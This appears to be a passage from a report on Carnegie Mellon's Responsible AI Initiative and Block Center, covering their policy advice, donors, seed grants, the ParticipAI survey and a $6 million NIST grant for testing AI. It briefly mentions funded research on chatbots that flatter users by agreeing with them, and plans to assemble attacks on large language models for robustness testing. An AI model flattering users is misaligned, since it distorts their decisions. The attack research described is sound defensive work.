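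Spektor and colleagues thank the NSF and the Block Center for funding and do not mention the initiative. Forlizzi connected her work to the initiative when she spoke at a Senate forum on 24 October 2023, alongside AI companies, investors and labor leaders. In *Statement to the US Senate*, Forlizzi (2023) identified herself as faculty lead for Responsible AI at the Block Center and cited the initiative's January 2023 brief, *Toward AI Accountability*, policy work that Ghani had also drawn on.

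She asked senators to bring workers into the design and deployment of AI, fund research on developing it sustainably, make developers consider risks before they build a product, and expand digital skills training. She warned that lessons from one workplace may not carry over to another. In her earlier research, staff in two hospital wings with the same layout had viewed the same robot very differently, though it did the same job in both. The staff's work differed because one wing treated cancer patients and the other cared for women who had just given birth.

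### AI 101

The initiative's best-known teaching program is "AI 101". Carnegie Mellon University says it teaches labor unions, media professionals and government representatives about the effects of AI on society, and credits the initiative with running it. CMU's description gives no dates, attendance figures or syllabus, so it is hard to tell whether the program was a regular course or a few talks.

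AI 101 also doesn't quite fit the education aim, which is to offer opportunities to CMU's own students, staff and faculty. CMU describes the program as community engagement. But it addresses a need raised at the NIST workshop, where participants wanted more practical training for people in government and nonprofits, who often have few resources for it.

### Advice for Pennsylvania and for stage workers

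On 20 September 2023, Governor Josh Shapiro signed an executive order at CMU on how Pennsylvania's state agencies may use generative AI. The order set standards for that use and created a Generative AI Governance Board. At the signing, CMU and Shapiro's administration announced an agreement to work together. Hartle and colleagues reported that the Block Center would advise the board, give the state access to faculty expertise and support further research.

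Those were all plans, and the announcement doesn't show what advice the board later received or whether the board followed any. The announcement names the Block Center as the state's partner and doesn't mention the initiative, although CMU uses a photograph of the signing on its Responsible AI page.

In early 2024 the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE), which represents film and stage crews, asked the Block Center to study how AI would affect its members' jobs. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the center's staff reviewed existing research and set up faculty groups on technology, intellectual property and governance, which met several times with union leaders. The researchers then produced a framework for the union to use in contract negotiations, covering how AI affects members' different roles.

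CMU then reports that IATSE and the Hollywood studios reached a memorandum of understanding in August 2024. CMU does not identify any contract term that came from its framework, though the order of its account suggests a connection. The two sides had already reached a tentative deal, including terms on AI, in late June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What's in the new IATSE deal?* (2024). Any help from CMU with those terms would have had to come within about six months of the union's request.

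IATSE had already created its own commission on AI and adopted a set of principles, described in ETCentric's *IATSE Unveils Its Core Principles for AI and Machine Learning*. The framework may still have helped its negotiators, since they couldn't learn from general principles how AI would affect a costume designer's or an editor's job. IATSE is not known to have said whether or how it used the framework.

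CMU credits the Block Center with this work too. Since its founding, the center has worked with the Technology Institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions, which includes IATSE and UNITE HERE. Forlizzi told senators that her hotel project grew out of contact with the institute. These partnerships therefore probably came about more through the Block Center's ties with organized labor than through the initiative.

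## Where the money comes from

The Responsible AI Initiative has no publicly known budget or founding gift of its own. Carnegie Mellon University once promised possible sponsors "a variety of new sponsorship opportunities soon" at the end of the initiative's web page. The later Responsible AI page lists no sponsors and no longer includes the offer. The NSF-Amazon grant went to Heidari's research project before the initiative existed. The large sums on record all went to other parts of the university, and most are only loosely connected to the initiative.

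### The gift behind the Block Center

Keith Block and Suzanne Kelley gave their $15 million in 2018, four years before the initiative began. Jahanian (2018), then CMU's interim president, told the campus that Block was vice chairman, president and chief operating officer of Salesforce and sat on its board. Carnegie Mellon University's release from the same day lists him as co-CEO, probably because someone updated the web page after a later promotion. Block had been a CMU trustee since 2014 and had long advised Ramayya Krishnan, then dean of Heinz College.

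CMU called this the "lead" gift, a fundraising term for a large early donation meant to attract others. It did not announce whether it would spend the $15 million or invest it and spend only the returns. Universities typically spend 4% to 5% of an endowment each year, which would give the center $600,000 to $750,000 a year indefinitely. Spending the gift itself over ten years would give the center $1.5 million a year until the money ran out.

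The gift may well have covered some of the initiative's staff and running costs, because the initiative is based in the center. No public accounts show how much, if any.

Paula Goldman, a Salesforce executive who worked on the ethical use of technology, spoke at the 2022 launch. Her work was sufficient reason to invite her. Block had left Salesforce by then, and no known source connects her invitation to his gift.

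### What the K&L Gates money pays for

The law firm's $10 million went to a different program, the K&L Gates Initiative. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Receives $10 Million From K&L Gates To Study Ethical Issues* (2016) lists what the money would support:

- one chair for a senior professor and one for a junior professor, both in ethics and computational technologies
- three fellowships for doctoral students in related fields
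- a conference every two years
- undergraduate scholarships
- an annual prize for a graduating senior

The donor's own release, K&L Gates' *Firm, Carnegie Mellon University Create $10 Million Endowment to Study Ethical Issues*, is more precise about the split. "Most of the gift" is for research and education on the ethics of AI and other computing. The rest endows the scholarships and the prize, which have no stated connection to ethics or computing. The prize goes to the senior who has best inspired other students to love learning, so a student in any field could win it. The 2026 award is therefore weak evidence that the K&L Gates Initiative was still working on AI.

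At the same 4% to 5% rate, the whole $10 million would produce $400,000 to $500,000 a year. Two chairs and three doctoral students could use up most of that, leaving little for anyone else's program.

The link to the Responsible AI Initiative is Hoda Heidari, who has co-led it and holds the junior chair. Carnegie Mellon was using that title for her by August 2023. Universities generally use chair funds for part of a professor's salary or research costs, so the law firm's gift probably supports one of the initiative's leaders rather than the initiative itself. The closest known case of shared costs is the February 2024 red-teaming workshop, which listed both programs as sponsors, but Carnegie Mellon did not publish what either contributed.

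### Seed grants

The Block Center's seed grants are small awards for early-stage research. Under the center's 2024–25 *Call for Proposals*, faculty from any department could request up to $80,000 for a 12-month project, though past awards had averaged about $50,000. They could spend the money on students, postdoctoral researchers, data, travel and events, but not on their own salaries, even in summer.

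Applicants for seed grants wrote three- or four-page proposals, which had to explain who in government or policy might want the findings, how likely the project was to attract more money, and from whom. The center's faculty leaders and staff then judged the proposals, partly on their prospects for further funding. A seed grant is supposed to get a team far enough to apply to a larger funder.

The center's seed grants from 2019 to 2024 totaled $2.4 million, according to its impact report. The report gives inconsistent figures for the number of projects, but at about $50,000 each, there would be roughly 48.

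Not all of the $2.4 million went to responsible AI. According to the Block Center's *Seed Funding* page, the center funded twelve projects in 2020, including work on the pandemic, racial inequities and election security. Other grants went to research on high-frequency stock trading and the value workers place on safety. Forlizzi's hotel research also received seed money.

In the 2024 call, the Responsible AI Initiative is one of three "program pillars", alongside the future of work and community-based research. The pillar's goals for proposals closely follow the initiative's four aims, so the initiative could influence what the center paid for without having its own fund.

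The best evidence of money passing through the initiative comes from 2023. After the July workshop with NIST, the Block Center promised to fund faculty research on putting the agency's AI Risk Management Framework into practice. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Heidari described this as seed funding "distributed through the Responsible AI Initiative". It is unclear whether the initiative also chose the recipients.

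Four projects on the Block Center's *Block Seed Fund Awards* page explicitly build on the framework:

| Lead researcher | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Jodi Forlizzi | Help product teams come up with many AI ideas and quickly check their value and risks |
| Rayid Ghani | Turn the framework into procedures, software tools and training for people who build AI for public policy |
| Ken Holstein | Let affected communities design the data used to evaluate AI systems |
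| Norman Sadeh | Adapt methods for finding privacy threats so that they cover AI risks |

A grant on the same list funds Heidari's study of how cities of different sizes buy AI, which is meant to produce templates and checklists. The page doesn't list dates or amounts for these awards, so some may not come from the 2023 round.

All three co-leads received seed grants from the center that houses their initiative. This isn't very surprising, since they organized the workshop and had worked on these subjects for years. If the 2024 salary rule already applied, they also could not pay themselves from the grants. But the 2024 call contains no rule for proposals from the center's own leaders and no mention of outside reviewers. Adding one reviewer from another university would be an easy safeguard.

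### ParticipAI, a grant with a published result

Maarten Sap received a seed grant for ParticipAI, a project on how ordinary people could help decide which uses of AI to develop. Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Particip-AI*. They recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 295 responded. They aimed for equal numbers from five ethnic categories and two age bands.

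The survey had four steps. Participants first listed tasks for two imaginary technologies: "Tech-X", which resembled the generative AI of the time, and "Tech-X 10", a far more capable version five to ten years away. They picked the task they thought AI would change most. They then described and rated the benefits of using AI for it, the harm if someone misused it and the harm if it worked badly. They imagined that nobody ever developed this use, and rated the harms and benefits of not having it. Finally, they decided whether developers should build it.

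About 86% of respondents thought Tech-X should exist, and 83% wanted developers to build the particular use they had picked. Of the tasks they suggested for Tech-X, 45.7% were about personal life and 5.2% about work, which Mun and colleagues contrast with the industry's focus on business. However, the survey introduced Tech-X with examples such as writing stories and making paintings, which may have steered people away from work-related ideas. The researchers acknowledge that their wording could have affected the answers.

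If people misused AI, participants worried about manipulation, misinformation and damage to mental health. If AI failed, they worried more about money and physical injury. They also mentioned losing trust in institutions such as medicine, a harm that Mun and colleagues found missing or less detailed in an expert list. The experts had paid more attention to environmental harm and to the workers who prepare data.

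Mun and colleagues modeled each person's verdict using the five ratings of harm and benefit. Their main statistical finding is that the expected harm of going without the technology had the largest coefficient, 0.27, compared with 0.16 for the benefits of developing it. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.07, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance. The gap is more convincing on a scale that also counts how sure people were of their verdict, where the coefficients are 0.41 and 0.17.

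Even then, the ratings may not have caused the verdicts. Among participants who rejected their own chosen use, 54.9% also thought Tech-X should not exist, compared with 13.9% of all participants. Someone who dislikes AI in general will probably both see little harm in doing without it and vote against developing it. The survey is more useful for getting people to consider the alternative than for proving how they decide.

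The study has other limits. All participants lived in the United States and were comfortable with online surveys. Three of the researchers sorted about a quarter of the written answers by hand and used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, for the rest. GPT-4's agreement with the human coders ranged from moderate to very high, depending on the question.

Participants earned roughly $1,200 in total before the website's fees, or about $4 each for a median of 25.2 minutes at $9.67 an hour. Researchers' time was probably the main expense. The Block Center was one of several funders, and the NSF supported one of the researchers. Mun and colleagues also thank DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a technology policy lab at the University of Washington whose supporters include Microsoft, but they do not mention the Responsible AI Initiative.

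### The 2026–2027 awards

The Block Center's *Block Announces 2026-2027 Seed Fund Projects and Fellows* lists six projects, all of which involve AI. In the largest experiment with a stated size, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann plan to test about 1,500 people to see when they want chatbots that agree with them and how this flattery affects their decisions. Taya Cohen and Tae Wan Kim, a former member of the initiative's advisory council, will compare AI advisers that give managers a moral verdict with ones that encourage them to reflect and ones that support what they already prefer.

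Sap has another grant, with Motahhare Eslami, to study AI "delegates" that communicate on a person's behalf. Sherry Wu's team will measure how much of a shared piece of work came from the person and how much from the AI. Holly Wiberg and Peter Zhang will use AI to plan rural health care, including hospital treatment at home.

Sarah Fox, Costa Samaras and Emma Strubell will work with Pennsylvania communities affected by data centers and write model ordinances that local governments could adopt.

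The center has not published the amounts. None of the initiative's three co-leads is among the recipients, and the announcement does not mention the initiative.

### Six million dollars from NIST

CMU's work with NIST led to a much larger grant than any of these. On 24 September 2024, NIST announced $6 million for the AI Measurement Science and Engineering Cooperative Research Center (AIMSEC), based at CMU. The center is meant to develop better ways to test AI systems, including their reliability, security and fairness. The money came from NIST's grant program for research on measurement.

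HigherGov's copy of the federal award record, *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center*, describes the plans in more detail. Researchers would classify the threats to large language models, assemble a set of attacks for testing new models and develop more realistic measures of how well models withstand attack. They would also look for ways to mathematically guarantee that models don't memorize confidential information, even if the answers became less exact.

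The Block Center called itself a "key partner" in AIMSEC and presented it as following from its earlier work with NIST on the risk framework and red-teaming. Krishnan, then the center's director, took charge of coordinating the research, and Ghani and Heidari were among the faculty involved. The $6 million award followed a workshop in 2023, seed grants for ideas from it and another workshop in 2024. That sequence suggests the seed projects helped bring in the award, as the center hopes seed grants will do. But no known document shows that NIST made the award because of those projects, and the federal record does not mention the initiative.

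The "key partner" label does not show how much of the grant the Block Center received. The award record lists no planned subawards, which are payments passed on to other organizations, but CMU could give part of the grant to its own center without one.

AIMSEC is now a separate center with Krishnan as its research director, according to AIMSEC's *Measuring & Managing AI Risk*. Carnegie Mellon University lists MARS, an open-source AI testing environment released in September 2026, and an October proposal for a national network of accredited sites for testing AI agents in cybersecurity. On 22 and 23 October, AIMSEC and Microsoft Research held a workshop on evaluating AI agents, planned for 120 people.

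By then the grant's original term had ended, on 1 October 2026. HigherGov's copy of the record dates from October 2024, so it would not show a later extension, and it is unclear what now funds the work.

The same CMU list includes the NIST workshop of July 2023 and the red-teaming workshop of February 2024 as AIMSEC news, though both took place before NIST funded the center. Both events also carry the names of the Block Center and the Responsible AI Initiative. Future research should be easier to attribute, because AIMSEC gives researchers a standard acknowledgment that includes the federal award number.

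### Donors and independence

Donors can influence research without interfering in a project. K&L Gates chose to endow professorships in ethics and computing, and Block and Kelley's gift created a center that first focused on the future of work. Researchers may also avoid subjects that would embarrass a donor, which is hard to detect because it results in studies not being written.

Both private donors may have had a stake in the subject. K&L Gates advises large companies, some of which will have to follow any rules on AI. Block was running much of a software company and was a CMU trustee. In their public announcements, CMU and the law firm do not describe any role for the donors in choosing professors or projects, or any safeguards against one.

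A company that has already endowed a chair has much less leverage over the person who holds it than a company that renews its support every year and can threaten to stop. Under the 2024 rules, the Block Center's faculty leaders and staff decide which projects receive seed grants. The center has also paid for research that some businesses would dislike, such as Forlizzi's work with the hotel workers' union. Funding a study critical of the kind of software Salesforce sells would be a harder test of the center's independence.

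NIST has the most explicit say over the research it funds. It requires AIMSEC's work to match its own AI priorities and support its AI Innovation Lab. These terms are normal for a research partnership with a government agency, and NIST states them openly. Heidari and her colleagues advise NIST on how to test AI while working in a center that NIST has paid for.
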